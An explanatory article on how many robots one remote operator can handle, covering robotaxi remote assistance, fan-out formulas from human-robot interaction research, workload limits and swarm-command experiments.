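# Operator-to-robot ratios and the limits of one person supervising many robots

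## What does a remote operator of a robot fleet do?

A remote operator works at a desk and helps robots that are somewhere else. Companies that run robotaxis (taxis with nobody in the driver's seat), delivery robots and household robots employ remote operators because the robots' software can handle most situations but not all. For example, a robotaxi may need help when a road crew sets out cones in an odd pattern or a traffic officer waves cars away from a closed street. An operator who can see through the robot's cameras can often resolve the problem faster than a technician could drive there.

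The number of robots that one operator can serve affects the cost of the service and how long a stuck robot blocks a road. The usual measure is robots per operator, meaning the number of robots in service divided by the number of remote operators on duty at the same moment. A company needs several employees to keep one operator on duty day and night. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, told the US senator Edward Markey that remote staff at Aurora, an American company with driverless trucks, work 12-hour shifts, four days in one week and three in the next. That averages 42 hours a week, so one desk staffed around the clock takes four people, before holidays and sickness. Six other companies also answered Markey's questions about remote staff in early 2026, and his office published all seven replies together. They describe the job in more detail than companies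 usually give.

### The path of a request

Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) describes how a human agent helps one of the company's robotaxis when it meets an unusual arrangement of cones at a construction site. The driving software cannot tell for certain which lane the cones close, so it sends the agent a question. The agent sees live video from the car's exterior cameras, which can be rewound, and a three-dimensional picture of what the software has detected around the car. The agent can then confirm which lane is closed, tell the car to use a particular lane or, in the most complex cases, propose a path. The software checks the advice against its own sensor data and follows or rejects it. If the car remains stuck, a roadside crew retrieves it.

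Companies differ in what their cars do while waiting for an agent's answer. Cars from Motional, another robotaxi developer, come to a safe stop and send a proposed plan with the request. In Motional's reply to Markey, the example is a blocked pick-up area, where the agent might approve the car's plan or suggest two consecutive lane changes to get around the blockage. Approving a plan presumably takes less time than working one out. Waymo's software keeps driving, or looking for a way to proceed, while it waits. Waymo told Markey that in the vast majority of cases the software resolves the question before the agent replies. Agents therefore answer fewer requests than they receive, though they may spend time on some that lapse before they reply.

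After the agent has replied and the car has moved on, the agent returns to what Waymo calls the "work assignment pool" and takes the next request, probably from a different car. If nobody replies, the robot needs a safe way to wait. Aurora requires its trucks to manage without an answer, for instance by pulling off the freeway.

The US National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) documents one request to a remote agent from start to finish. On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was loading pupils with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car's software sent an agent in Novi, Michigan, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent replied "No", and the car drove past the bus. Five other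 vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody crashed. The board had not yet determined a cause when it published the report.

The software had correctly stopped the car and sent the right question to the remote agent, who answered it wrongly. Waymo designed its software to reject unsafe suggestions, but that safeguard did not keep the car from driving on. Reply speed alone is therefore a poor measure of an operator's work, and Waymo scores its agents on correctness as well as time. Agents' mistakes do not fully explain the wider problem with school buses, however. Coglianese (2026) reported in *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* that the US road safety regulator opened an inquiry into those vehicles in November 2026. The regulator is examining whether a software update made under an earlier recall fixed the cars' tendency to stop for a school bus and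 then pass it.

Much of an operator's day has little to do with driving. Wong interviewed remote staff at the Chinese robotaxi company Pony.ai for *China's robotaxis are creating a new kind of desk job*. One operator might call a passenger about an unfastened seat belt, then another about earphones left in a car, and later direct a car away from a closed road. Another took a call from an angry rider who turned out to be frightened because the car had made a normal U-turn in fast traffic. At Waymo, some requests are simple checks on whether a car is occupied or clean, while a senior team deals with collisions, the police and tow trucks.

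The mix of requests also changes as the software improves. In 2022, about 90% of Motional's remote interactions concerned unusual stationary obstacles; by early 2026, the share was about 6%. Similarly, Pony.ai's staff told Wong that cars that used to stop behind a parked vehicle and wait for guidance now usually drive around it. The easy requests seem to disappear first, so a fleet that sends half as many requests as before may still need more than half as much operator time.

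### Assisting, driving and watching

All of this is remote assistance, in which a person answers a query from the robot or suggests a plan, and the robot's own software carries out the movement. Two other jobs often go by similar names. In remote driving, a person controls the robot's movement directly from a distance; for robot arms and humanoid robots, this is called teleoperation. In continuous monitoring, a person watches one or more robots the whole time for trouble that the robots have not reported. Engineers treat the three as separate functions. BSI's *Intelligent transport systems*, a technical standard for supporting slow driverless vehicles on fixed routes, covers remote monitoring, remote assistance and remote driving, and confines remote driving to "very limited conditions".

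Waymo's agents assist cars without continuously following any car or group of cars. They see a car's surroundings only when the car's software sends a request. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) rejects a comparison with aircraft dispatchers because a dispatcher follows a flight for its whole duration.

Tesla's operators also work from a queue of requests, but they can do more. They may advise the car, change its path, nudge it a short way forwards or backwards or, as a last resort, drive it. According to Tesla's reply to Markey, an operator can take control only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and can then drive it at no more than 10 mph. The purpose is to get a badly placed car out of the way without waiting for somebody to reach it.

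Remote driving is difficult even at those speeds. In August 2026, a Tesla in Dallas was wedged between a concrete mixer truck and a parked SUV. A remote operator took control and moved the car forward, touching the SUV at about 0.4 mph. In Austin the same month, an operator drove another Tesla into a dumpster in an alley at about 1 mph. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla remote operators keep crashing its ‘Robotaxis,’ data shows*, found both cases in federal crash filings and counted five such crashes. The fastest seems to have been in January 2026, when an operator hit a construction barricade at about 9 mph, according to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*. Tesla's crash reports include only crashes, so Lambert's observation that every remote takeover in them ended in a collision doesn't show how often takeovers lead to crashes. Nobody outside the company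 can calculate that rate, because Tesla did not tell Markey how often its operators step in.

Remote driving seems to be less of a last resort at Baidu, the Chinese company behind the Apollo Go robotaxis. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith rode in Baidu's cars in Wuhan and Waymo's in San Francisco in early 2025. He writes in *Comparing Robotaxis* that when a Baidu car needs help, a remote driver steers, brakes and accelerates it with controls like those of a car. Smith suspected that this happened on some of his Wuhan rides, when the car's driving style changed in heavy traffic, but he could not confirm it.

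Some critics think the line between assisting and driving is less clear than companies suggest. Koopman argues in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* that Waymo has remote human drivers "in a very real sense", even if they are not full teleoperators. The Austin bus case gives this view some support, since the car went ahead directly after a one-word answer. Waymo also has a tool that lets a specially trained agent prompt a stopped car to creep off a fast road at 2 mph, though by February 2026 nobody had used it outside training. The dispute matters a good deal for legal responsibility and for what qualifications operators should have, but less for the number of robots per operator, which depends mainly on how long each robot occupies a person.

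A much smaller service in the Japanese town of Eiheiji uses continuous monitoring. In May 2023 the town began running seven-seat electric carts, with no operator on board, along about 2 kilometres of a walking trail. One person remotely watches up to three carts (The Japan Times, 2023). Researchers led by Coventry University later concluded that one person can safely monitor up to five self-driving vehicles (Moran, 2025, *How many autonomous vehicles can one person monitor*).

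### Why the three jobs allow such different numbers

A person who watches robots divides their attention among all of them, including the ones that are working properly, so each added robot leaves less attention for the others even when nothing goes wrong. Better software does not reduce this work unless the company decides that nobody needs to watch the robots anymore.

An operator driving a robot remotely gives it their full attention until the drive ends. The operator is free between drives, so a company can still have many robots per operator if the robots rarely need driving, but that number falls quickly towards one if they need it often.

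With remote assistance, a robot takes up no operator time until it sends a request, which may take only seconds to handle. Waymo can therefore have about 70 agents on duty for some 3,000 vehicles, while Eiheiji allows three carts per person. The ratios differ because the two jobs are different, not because of how hard or how well people work.

Five terms familiar to call-centre managers describe a remote operator's workload. One is the request rate, which is how often a robot requests help per hour, mile or trip. Waymo tracks this rate by city and time of day to decide how many agents to schedule. Another is handling time, which runs from when an operator opens a request to when they close it.

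Waiting time runs from the robot's request until an operator opens it. It is separate from latency, the delay of the signal itself. Waymo reports a median one-way latency of about 150 milliseconds for its American centres and 250 for those abroad. That delay hardly matters if every agent is busy and the request has to wait in a queue.

Utilisation is the share of an operator's time on duty spent handling requests. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, monitors this figure across its centres in real time. According to its reply to Markey, when the load gets too high Zoox brings in more operators, moves sessions to another centre or reduces the number of robotaxis available to riders.

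Pooling means that any free operator takes the next request from any robot, instead of each operator having a fixed set of robots. This prevents one operator from sitting idle while a colleague has three robots waiting. In practice, pools are divided into groups that handle different requests. Waymo's system sends a request only to an agent with the right certificate for it, and the most complex emergencies go only to the senior team in the United States, so a free agent in the Philippines can't help a car that has just had a collision.

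### A fleet of 100 robots

To illustrate these terms with round, hypothetical numbers, suppose 100 robots are in service, each needs help about once an hour, and each request takes two minutes to handle. Waymo says its agents' advice arrives within seconds on average, but helping a frightened passenger or responding to a collision can take far longer than two minutes.

The fleet produces 100 requests an hour, which take 200 minutes of operator time. Three operators can do only 180 minutes of work an hour, so the backlog grows by 20 minutes of work every hour. Four operators can keep pace on average, at 25 robots each and 83% utilisation. Five operators would have 20 robots each and 67% utilisation, and ten would have 10 robots each and 33% utilisation.

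If better software halved the request rate and handling time stayed the same, two operators could handle the fleet at the same 83%, with 50 robots each. If every request instead needed ten minutes of remote driving, the work would total 1,000 minutes an hour, and the company would need at least 17 operators, or one for about every six robots. Watching all 100 robots continuously would take 34 people at Eiheiji's limit of three robots per person, or 20 at the Coventry limit of five, even when no robot needed help.

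## How is the number of robots one person can handle calculated?

In the hypothetical fleet of 100 robots, four operators could keep up and three could not, so the most one operator can handle is between 25 and 33. Researchers use the term "maximum fan-out" for the largest number of robots one person can operate effectively at the same time. In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (2003), Olsen and Goodrich derived the usual formula for it from two lengths of time.

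### Neglect time and interaction time

Neglect time is how long a robot can be left alone before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Olsen and Goodrich's example is a simple robot that drives on a compass heading until it meets a tree or a rock, and then stops. Its neglect time is how long it drives before stopping, which is shorter in a denser forest.

Interaction time is how long a person needs to bring a robot back to acceptable performance. Olsen and Goodrich prefer the term "interaction effort" because most of the work is thinking, which can't be timed with a stopwatch.

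A robot alternates between the two. Suppose a robot in the hypothetical fleet runs for 60 minutes alone and then needs two minutes of help. The whole cycle lasts 62 minutes, and the operator spends two of them on this robot. Olsen and Goodrich call the operator's share of time the robot attention demand:

robot attention demand = interaction time / (interaction time + neglect time) = 2 / 62, or about 3.2%

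Fan-out is the inverse of this share, because it is the number of such shares that fit into all of the operator's time:

fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time = (60 + 2) / 2 = 31 robots

Counting gives the same answer. While one robot runs alone for 60 minutes, the operator can help 30 others for two minutes each, which makes 31 robots including the first. The operator is then always busy, and some robots will have to wait unless requests arrive exactly two minutes apart.

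Fan-out depends only on the ratio of neglect time to interaction time. Either doubling the neglect time to 120 minutes or halving the interaction time to one minute raises fan-out to 61 robots. In remote driving the neglect time is close to zero, so fan-out is about one.

Changing one of the times often affects the other. A robot that took its orders as statements in formal logic might run alone for much longer, but writing the orders could take so long that the operator could handle fewer robots. Neglect time is also easy to inflate, since a slower robot takes longer to reach the next obstacle. A delivery robot that travelled at half speed might need help half as often per hour, which would roughly double the fan-out. But each robot would also make half as many deliveries, so the total would not rise.

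### Measuring fan-out with people

A year later, Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, found that neglect time was hard to measure. They put simulated robots in random places, gave them random goals and timed how long they ran before arriving or getting stuck. These times were consistently longer than those they saw when people used the robots. Videotapes showed that users redirected robots that were heading for a dead end, and many gave short, safe goals because they did not trust the robots with longer ones. The robots also often kept moving while a user was still dealing with them, and the first method did not account for this overlap.

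Olsen and Wood therefore switched to activity time, which runs from a user's command until the robot stops making progress or receives another command. The formula became:

fan-out = activity time / interaction time

Activity time equals neglect time plus any part of the interaction during which the robot keeps working. If a robot in the hypothetical fleet works throughout the two minutes of help, its activity time is 62 minutes and fan-out is still 31. If it stands still during the help, its activity time is 60 minutes and fan-out is 30. Whether a robotaxi stops while it gets help, as Motional's cars do, therefore changes fan-out by at most one robot in this calculation. A bigger difference from neglect time is that activity time also depends on the user's trust in the robot, which makes it more realistic but means it no longer describes the robot alone.

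The most direct way to measure fan-out is to give people more and more robots until extra robots stop improving the result. Olsen and Wood described this plateau but decided that finding it was impractical, because they would have had to test many people with each number of robots, on tasks lasting 20 minutes to several hours. Instead they gave each person 18 simulated robots, more than anybody could use, and counted how many were working on average.

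Users had to find ten targets in a maze, each part of which stayed dark until a robot reached it. They dragged a marker on the screen to show each robot where to go. One type of robot stopped at the first obstacle, a second bounced off obstacles, and a third detected nearby obstacles and planned a path around them. Some of the first paid volunteers made little effort, so Olsen and Wood had people race for cash prizes in groups of eight.

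| Robot type | Fan-out, 35% obstacles | Interaction effort, 35% obstacles | Fan-out, 22% obstacles | Interaction effort, 22% obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops at obstacles | 1.46 | 3.06 | 1.84 | 2.88 |
| Bounces off obstacles | 2.94 | 2.77 | 3.36 | 3.38 |
| Plans a path | 5.11 | 2.88 | 9.09 | 2.69 |

Olsen and Wood calculated interaction effort by dividing activity time by fan-out. All three robot types had the same controls, so if the formula was right, the effort should have been the same for each. The differences were not statistically significant. A smaller display, which forced people to scroll around the maze, raised the calculated effort by 25% to 46%, as a worse interface should. But nobody timed the interactions directly, and a formula that was wrong by the same factor for every robot would also have passed this test.

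Another race showed a problem with applying the formula to large fleets. When the bouncing robots ran at a fifth of their top speed, fan-out rose from 1.62 to 4.44, but interaction effort also rose, from 2.53 to 3.51. Olsen and Wood explain that an operator has to choose which robot to help and recall what it was doing, as well as solve its problem and enter a command. Choosing and recalling take longer with more robots, so an interaction time measured with three robots is probably too short to use in a calculation for 30 robots.

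Even in the best result in the table, 9.09, about half of the 18 robots were idle at any moment. This does no harm in a simulated maze, but an idle robotaxi may be blocking a street with a passenger inside.

Researchers still use the formula to estimate how many drones one person can control. In *FleetScape* (Xu, Garcia and colleagues, 2026), six professional pilots inspected buildings with fleets of up to 15 simulated drones. The pilots could supervise five to ten drones while keeping track of what was happening, but with more, they mostly reacted to alerts.

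### What counts as acceptable performance

Neglect time depends on how far a robot's performance may fall before somebody has to step in. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, used two curves to show the effect of this threshold. The neglect-impact curve shows how a robot's expected performance declines after the operator turns to something else, and the interface-efficiency curve shows how it recovers once the operator comes back. Recovery is delayed while the operator works out what has happened, and performance may keep falling in the meantime.

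To calculate fan-out from the curves, the designer first chooses the lowest acceptable performance. The first curve then gives the neglect time, which is the longest the operator can stay away, allowing for the slow start when the operator returns. The second gives the time needed to restore the robot. Raising the minimum performance shortens the neglect time, so the operator can handle fewer robots, but each performs better.

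Crandall and colleagues measured the curves with 40 students, who guided simulated robots through mazes. Some students steered with a joystick, some told the robot what to do at the next junction, and some gave it a series of waypoints. When a student finished with a robot, the software locked it for 5 to 60 seconds while the student guided a second robot or did two-digit sums. After 30 seconds of neglect, robots with waypoints were still making progress at about 40% of their capacity, while the others had stopped or nearly stopped.

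Eight people then guided a real robot through a condemned building and played Tetris while it ran alone. Junction-by-junction instructions gave better peak performance than waypoints, partly because errors in the real robot's estimate of its position put the waypoints in the wrong places. But performance fell less with waypoints when the operator neglected the robot. The better method therefore depends on how much else the operator has to do.

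A robotaxi company also has to choose how long a stopped car can wait. An empty car waiting at the kerb may be acceptable for ten minutes, but a car stopped in a traffic lane is a problem immediately. If the company tolerates longer stops, its calculated neglect time and fan-out go up even though its cars and staff are no better.

Crandall and colleagues also extended the calculation to teams of different robots. Under their rule, each robot's neglect time must be long enough for the operator to deal with all the others. Suppose one robot in the hypothetical fleet could run alone for only ten minutes. The operator could help five others in that time, so the rule would limit the team to six. This is stricter than necessary, because the operator could visit that robot several times for each visit to the others. If only the operator's total time counted, the limit would be about 26.

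### Time lost before help begins

In the original formula, help starts the moment a robot needs it. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added the time a robot spends waiting because the operator is busy with another one, and the time it spends waiting because the operator has not noticed the problem:

fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + time in the queue + time unnoticed) + 1

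With no waiting, this gives the same answer as the original formula. If each robot in the hypothetical fleet waited one minute in the queue, fan-out would fall from 31 to 21. If each problem also went unnoticed for a minute, it would fall to 16. The effect is large because each interaction takes only two minutes. If interactions took ten minutes, the same two minutes of waiting would lower fan-out only from 7 to 6.

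Cummings and Mitchell tested their formula with 12 people, nine of them military officers or officer trainees. Each person supervised four simulated drones attacking air defences and changed the drones' plans when the situation changed, using one of four planning displays. The simplest display was a table of text. The most automated one armed and fired the drones' weapons unless the operator objected within 30 seconds.

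Interactions averaged about 82 seconds, time in the queue about 35, and time unnoticed about 264. Under the heavier workload, including the waits reduced the calculated fan-out by 36% for the most automated display and by up to 67% for the others. Another display warned of busy periods and suggested schedule changes, but people who used it concentrated so hard on improving the schedule that they overlooked drones in trouble. Only three people used each display, so the percentages are rough. Cummings and Mitchell present their formula as an upper limit, not a forecast.

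Remote assistance should remove much of the time that problems go unnoticed, because the robot reports them itself. It does not help when the robot's software fails to recognise a problem, because the operator then receives no request.

The time in the queue is harder to account for because it depends on how many robots the operator has, which is the number the formula is meant to produce. The 35 seconds that Cummings and Mitchell measured with four drones would probably be far too short for 20 drones. Calculating the wait for a given number of robots requires queueing theory.

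A simpler precaution is to leave the operator some spare time. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which operators performed significantly worse when they were busy more than 70% of the time. In the hypothetical fleet, that limit would allow 21 robots per operator instead of 31.

### When the operator misjudges the robot

A newer model centers on the distrust that distorted Olsen and Wood's first measurements. In *Fan-Out Revisited*, Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025) replaced neglect time with two quantities: how long the robot can run alone, and how long its operator thinks it can. The robot's real ability sets an upper limit, called potential fan-out. Actual fan-out falls further below that limit as the gap between the operator's estimate and the robot's ability grows. In their experiment, the two most common older models both overestimated fan-out.

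A rough calculation with the original formula shows why the gap matters. Suppose a robot can run alone for 60 minutes, but its operator expects trouble after 20 and steps in then for 2 minutes. The operator can handle only (20 + 2) / 2 = 11 such robots. Now suppose the robot can run for only 20 minutes, but the operator believes it can run for 60. The operator takes on 31 robots and returns to each after an hour, when it has been idle for 40 minutes. On average only 11 of the 31 are working, the same number as when the operator trusted the robots too little.

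*A Human Multi-Agent Teaming Testbed* (Perkins, Sevil and Johnson, 2025) describes a computer game designed to measure these quantities. The player has to send robots to collect keys and open a series of locks before time runs out, and using only one robot is too slow. Each time the player gives a robot a job, they also estimate how long it will work alone. They have to rely on that estimate because the game does not show the robots' live positions between visits. The software calculates how long the robot can actually work alone and counts the active robots every second.

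In that version, a robot's working time can be calculated directly from its speed and the distance it has to travel. A second version has walls and traffic, which make the time harder to predict. *Investigating the Role of Uncertainty in Scalability of Human Multi-Robot Teams* (2025) reports another experiment in a new setting with more uncertainty, where the new model was again more accurate than two older ones. *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams* (Perkins, 2025) extends the model to operators who command robots in groups. Group commands let one person run more robots, but the person sees less of each robot and has less control over it.

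A robotaxi's software determines when to request help, so a remote assistant doesn't have to guess when the car will need it. But the software can also be wrong about the car's abilities. It may request help too early and waste an assistant's time, as when a Waymo car resolves its own question before the assistant replies. If it requests help too late or not at all, the car may make a mistake that an assistant could have prevented.

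In most fan-out experiments, people plan the mission or hand out tasks, which is a different job from remote assistance. Perkins, Sevil and Johnson listed 17 earlier studies, and in only three did the person work as a help desk for stuck robots. They deliberately designed their own game to resemble the other 14. Someone who only answers requests does not have to keep a whole mission in mind or choose the next robot to direct, so a robotaxi agent can probably handle more robots than the people in those experiments, even if each problem takes just as long to solve.

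### Averages, independence and bunching

The formulas use average times, but one request may take ten seconds and the next half an hour. *Scheduling for Humans and Team Size Issues in Multirobot Supervisory Control* reports simulations in which the maximum team size depended on how much both times varied and on the order in which the operator helped the robots. The maximum was never lower than fan-out, which seems to contradict the finding that the older models overestimate.

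The likely explanation is that a team can include more robots than are working at any one time. If requests come irregularly, an operator with 31 robots sometimes has nothing to do, so a 32nd robot adds some useful work, although the robots also wait more often. But an operator who needs two minutes per robot can restart at most 30 robots an hour. Each then runs alone for an hour, so on average no more than 30 can be running alone at once, however many the company assigns.

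The formulas also assume that one robot's progress does not affect another's. Crandall and colleagues tested this assumption by measuring the curves with 13 people, then using the curves to predict how quickly 24 others, with three robots each, would collect nine goals. The predictions were close in simple mazes, but in complex ones, people whose robots needed frequent guidance finished sooner than predicted. Any robot could collect any goal, so they spread the robots out, used whichever was near a new goal and ignored the rest. If a robotaxi gets stuck, the company can similarly send another car to the waiting passenger, but it still has to deal with the stuck car.

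Robots can also make each other's work harder. In Olsen and Wood's early runs, all the robots started in one corner and got in each other's way, which kept fan-out low. A robotaxi stuck in a narrow street may also block the one behind it, so one problem produces two requests for help.

Requests may also come in bunches, because robots tend to have trouble in the same places. Nickerson and Skiena (2005), in *Attention and Communication*, simulated vehicles that needed a remote driver in certain parts of a route, such as roundabouts. When those parts made up 30% of the route, the formula gave a fan-out of 3.3. Even with departures timed so that no two vehicles needed the driver at once, the simulated fan-out was only 2.8 when the vehicles took different routes and 2.3 when they all took the same one.

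That planning required knowing in advance where every vehicle in the simulation would need help. Nickerson and Skiena also considered the case without it, using an average of 161 seconds per intervention from an earlier test of remote driving. If four vehicles need the same driver at once, the last waits more than eight minutes, even if the driver was idle beforehand.

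## What happens to people's decisions when they are given more robots?

People with more robots usually take about as long to help each one, but they get worse at choosing which to help next and at judging how many they can manage. In a search task that two MIT researchers tested repeatedly, total output stopped rising at about six robots, while losses grew. Most fan-out formulas don't account for this because they are based on the assumption that an operator makes equally good decisions with any number of robots.

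### More robots, more losses

Crandall and Cummings (2007), in *Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, gave 12 people, mostly students, teams of two, four, six or eight simulated robots. The robots had eight minutes to fetch objects from a maze before it blew up with everything inside. People sent each robot to an object, helped it pick the object up and sent it out again. They helped by finding a city on a map of the United States, which stood in for the help a real robot might need to recognise an object. The score was the number of objects collected minus the number of robots lost.

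The number of objects collected rose with team size up to six robots, then levelled off. Teams of six and eight collected only about three more objects than teams of two, though they went deeper into the maze to get them, and they lost more robots than the smaller teams. The best size was between four and six, depending on how much a robot was worth compared with an object. If the penalty for losing a robot had been ten points instead of one, four would probably have been the better choice.

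Crandall and Cummings repeated the task with 64 people in *A Predictive Model for Human-Unmanned Vehicle Systems* (2008) and again found that the score peaked at about six robots. Beyond that, it appeared to fall. A person with eight robots could have avoided this by leaving two outside. Some people did, but the average person sent more than six into the maze in the first minute. Near the end, people often sent in more robots than they could get out, then spent the last minute rerouting them, often too late, even though a display had warned them that time was running out.

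The decline therefore came at least partly from people overestimating what they could handle. A robotaxi agent can't make the same mistake, because the company decides how many cars are on the road. But a company that sets its ratio by asking operators how many robots they think they can manage may set it too high.

### Choosing the next robot

The first maze experiment measured the time people spent on each robot separately from their choices between robots. Interaction time was only about two seconds shorter with eight robots than with two, but people chose the right robot less often as the team grew. Crandall and Cummings identified the "right" robot by simulating many strategies and finding a nearly ideal one, so the scores for these choices are estimates.

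People also left each robot alone for much longer when they had more of them, partly because the robots travelled further and partly because people with two robots tended to micromanage, changing a robot's route whenever it seemed to behave oddly. People with eight usually let a robot reach its goal. A trial with only two robots would therefore make the robots look more dependent on help than they are, and the fan-out calculated from it would be too low.

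This is compatible with Olsen and Wood's finding that effort per robot rose as the number of robots increased, because their figure included the time spent choosing a robot and recalling what it was doing. The extra time seems to go into this switching rather than into helping the robot.

A remote assistant doesn't have to choose the next robot, but still has to understand a new scene with each request. This is probably harder than in the maze, where all the robots shared one map. A robotaxi agent may switch from handling a construction site in one city to a blocked driveway in another.

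A company can underestimate the time operators lose when switching between robots if it measures handling time with operators who stay with one robot. Suppose the two-minute handling time in the hypothetical fleet of 100 robots came from such a test, and switching adds 15 seconds to each request. Four operators would then be busy 94% of the time instead of 83%.

### Missed events

Operators who monitor robots continuously can also miss problems. *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (Hunt, Landowska and colleagues, 2026) tested a simple version of this monitoring task with 34 online volunteers. They watched seven-second clips of 4 to 24 simulated drones, one of which disappeared. After each clip, they named the missing drone's colour and rated their workload.

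When the number of drones changed by two or four from one clip to the next, accuracy showed no clear pattern. When it changed by eight or more, people were less accurate after an increase and more accurate after a decrease than when the number stayed the same. After small decreases, their workload ratings tended to stay high, as if they had not yet recovered from the larger group.

These effects were modest, and seven-second clips are weak evidence about an eight-hour shift. But they suggest that decisions depend on sudden changes in the number of robots as well as on the total. At Eiheiji, for example, an operator who took over a colleague's three carts during a break would go from three to six at once. Even if one person could safely watch six carts, the first few minutes after the handover might be the riskiest.

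### Adding a second operator

If one person has too many robots, a company can add another person instead of removing robots. Whetten, Goodrich and Guo, in *Beyond Robot Fan-Out*, compared people working alone with pairs who shared the same simulated robots. In the easier version, six robots searched buildings for bombs. The harder version added eight robots that swept the ground for mines. Eight individuals and eight pairs played each version. The comparison covers the first 20 minutes.

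| Measure | One person | Two people together |
|---|---|---|
| Bombs found with 6 robots | 5.0 | 7.1 |
| Robots in use with 6 robots | 3.5 | 4.4 |
| Mines found with 14 robots | 28.0 | 30.5 |

Pairs found about two more bombs and fewer than three more mines than people working alone. Whetten and colleagues explain that the task limited the pairs. They had only five buildings to search, and most mines lay near the entrances, so the rest were harder to find.

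A second person helped more with a side task than with finding mines. Every 12 or 13 seconds, a "commander" asked a question in a chat window that also contained irrelevant messages. In the harder version, each member of a pair answered 42% more questions than a person working alone and reported 27% less time pressure. A single operator could find nearly as many mines as a pair but miss many more questions. A robotaxi company that counted only completed requests might overlook a similar problem, such as busy agents missing details that passengers mention.

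Pairs found more mines when one person controlled most of the mine-sweepers. The correlation was strong (0.89) but came from only eight pairs. Nobody assigned the roles, so better pairs may have been more likely to divide the work this way. Chandarana, Shyr and Tyson (2023), in *Predictive Model for Workload in Remote Operators During sUAS Contingency Scenarios*, note that much remains unknown about how several operators would work together on a shared pool of drones.

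### Is 70% a limit?

The number of robots is a crude measure of workload, because one difficult robot can take more of an operator's time than ten easy ones. Utilisation, the share of time the operator is busy, is more useful, and the 70% limit that Cummings and Mitchell took from earlier studies is a common reference point.

The idea that overloaded people perform worse is well supported. *Mixed Initiative Systems for Human-Swarm Interaction* (2018), a survey of the research, reports that both very high and very low workloads harm performance. Ten operators at 33% utilisation in the hypothetical fleet therefore might not make better decisions than five at 67%.

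The evidence for a threshold at exactly 70% is weaker. The maze experiments varied the number of robots, not utilisation, so they can't confirm it. In a simulation by Whetten and colleagues, total performance was highest when the operator was busy only 50% of the time. But the simulated operator used some of the spare time to improve robots that were still working acceptably, which a remote assistant who sees a car only after it requests help can't do. The simulation also left out mistakes and any loss from switching between robots, and Whetten and colleagues warn that the best amount of spare time depends on the model's settings.

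A fall in output when operators are busy more than 70% of the time also doesn't prove that they are making worse decisions. Requests arrive irregularly, so robots wait longer as an operator gets busier, even if every answer is as good as before. A study that measures only completed work can't distinguish worse decisions from longer waits.

An average can also hide periods of overload. An operator who is busy for all of one half-hour and 40% of the next averages 70%, but has no spare time in the first. The 70% limit leaves a sensible margin for planning, but the evidence does not show that answers suddenly get worse above it.

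### Robots that depend on each other

Crandall and Cummings gave their robots independent tasks, so neglecting one robot did not stop the others. But when two robots push a heavy box together and one stops, the box turns or gets stuck, and the operator has to correct both before doing anything else.

Researchers call this extra work coordination demand, the share of a robot's neglect time that the operator has to spend on its partners. Suppose a robot can run alone for ten minutes after two minutes of help. If all robots are independent, one operator can handle six. Now suppose the robots work in pairs, and the operator has to spend four of those ten minutes on the partner, instead of two, to keep the pair in step. The coordination demand is 40%. Each pair takes six minutes of every 12-minute cycle, so the operator can handle only two pairs, or four robots.

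If the operator has to drive both robots directly, coordination demand reaches 100%, leaving no time for a second pair. Software can reduce the demand by making one robot follow the other automatically, so the operator directs only the leader.

Robotaxis mostly work independently, but they can depend on each other. If two cars meet in a narrow street and neither can pass, the agent has to decide which one should back up, and the other can't move until the first has backed up. Two agents handling one car each might give conflicting instructions.

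### Commanding a group

An operator can also direct many robots at once with one command. The operator's workload then depends mainly on the number of commands, not the number of robots.

*Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (Becker, Ertel and McLurkin, 2014) describes an online game in which players used between 1 and 500 simulated robots to push an object through a maze. Every robot received the same command, and the robots' combined force was the same whatever their number. Players were fastest with about 130 robots. Becker and colleagues suggest that this optimum may have come from the sizes of the robots, the object and the obstacles. If so, it was not caused by a limit on the player's attention.

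In another version of the game, players who saw only the swarm's average position finished faster than those who saw every robot. Those who saw the average and how widely the robots had spread out did best. Showing the operator more detail can therefore make a swarm harder to control.

A real swarm needs more independence than this, because its robots have to avoid obstacles and divide up the work. DARPA, the US military's research agency, tested several ways to provide that independence in its OFFSET programme. In *Scale-Invariant Specifications for Human-Swarm Systems* (2022), a person uses touchscreen gestures to mark where robots should concentrate, and the system sends the same target pattern to every robot. *Ergodic Specifications for Flexible Swarm Control* (2020) describes how each robot then calculates its own movements to match the pattern, so nobody has to direct the robots individually.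 The developers still planned to test how much this reduced the operator's mental load.

A robotaxi company can rarely use group commands like these because its cars are on different trips and have different problems. Advice about one car's blocked lane doesn't help the others. When cars do share a problem, such as a closed street, one instruction to avoid it could help many of them.

### One commander, a hundred robots

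OFFSET's final trials, in November 2021, tested group commands under much harder conditions. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) describes a swarm of small drones and ground robots that one person commanded in a mock town at Fort Campbell, a US Army base. Most of the main trials used 80 to 90 real robots and at least 30 simulated ones. The robots, which simulated enemies could disable, searched for targets marked with printed tags.

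The commander wore a virtual-reality headset and usually started with a prepared plan. The commander could then give further commands, such as "surveil this building", to many robots at once, and the software could choose which robots to send. Drones with low batteries could arrange their own replacements. In an interview for Oregon State University's *How many robots can a single human supervise?*, Adams compared the commands to a quarterback's plays in American football, which need only small adjustments before use. Workload rose while the commander prepared a play and dropped once it was under way.

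Every five seconds, software estimated the commander's workload from measurements such as heart rate, breathing and speech. About 3% of the 12,181 usable estimates were 60 or more out of 100, which counted as overload. The score does not measure utilisation, so this result is not evidence for or against the 70% limit.

The 3% figure is also uncertain because it relies on an estimate of visual workload. The headset left no room for an eye tracker, so Adams and colleagues used an average from a model of another task. One of the two commanders rated visual workload as the largest part of the job.

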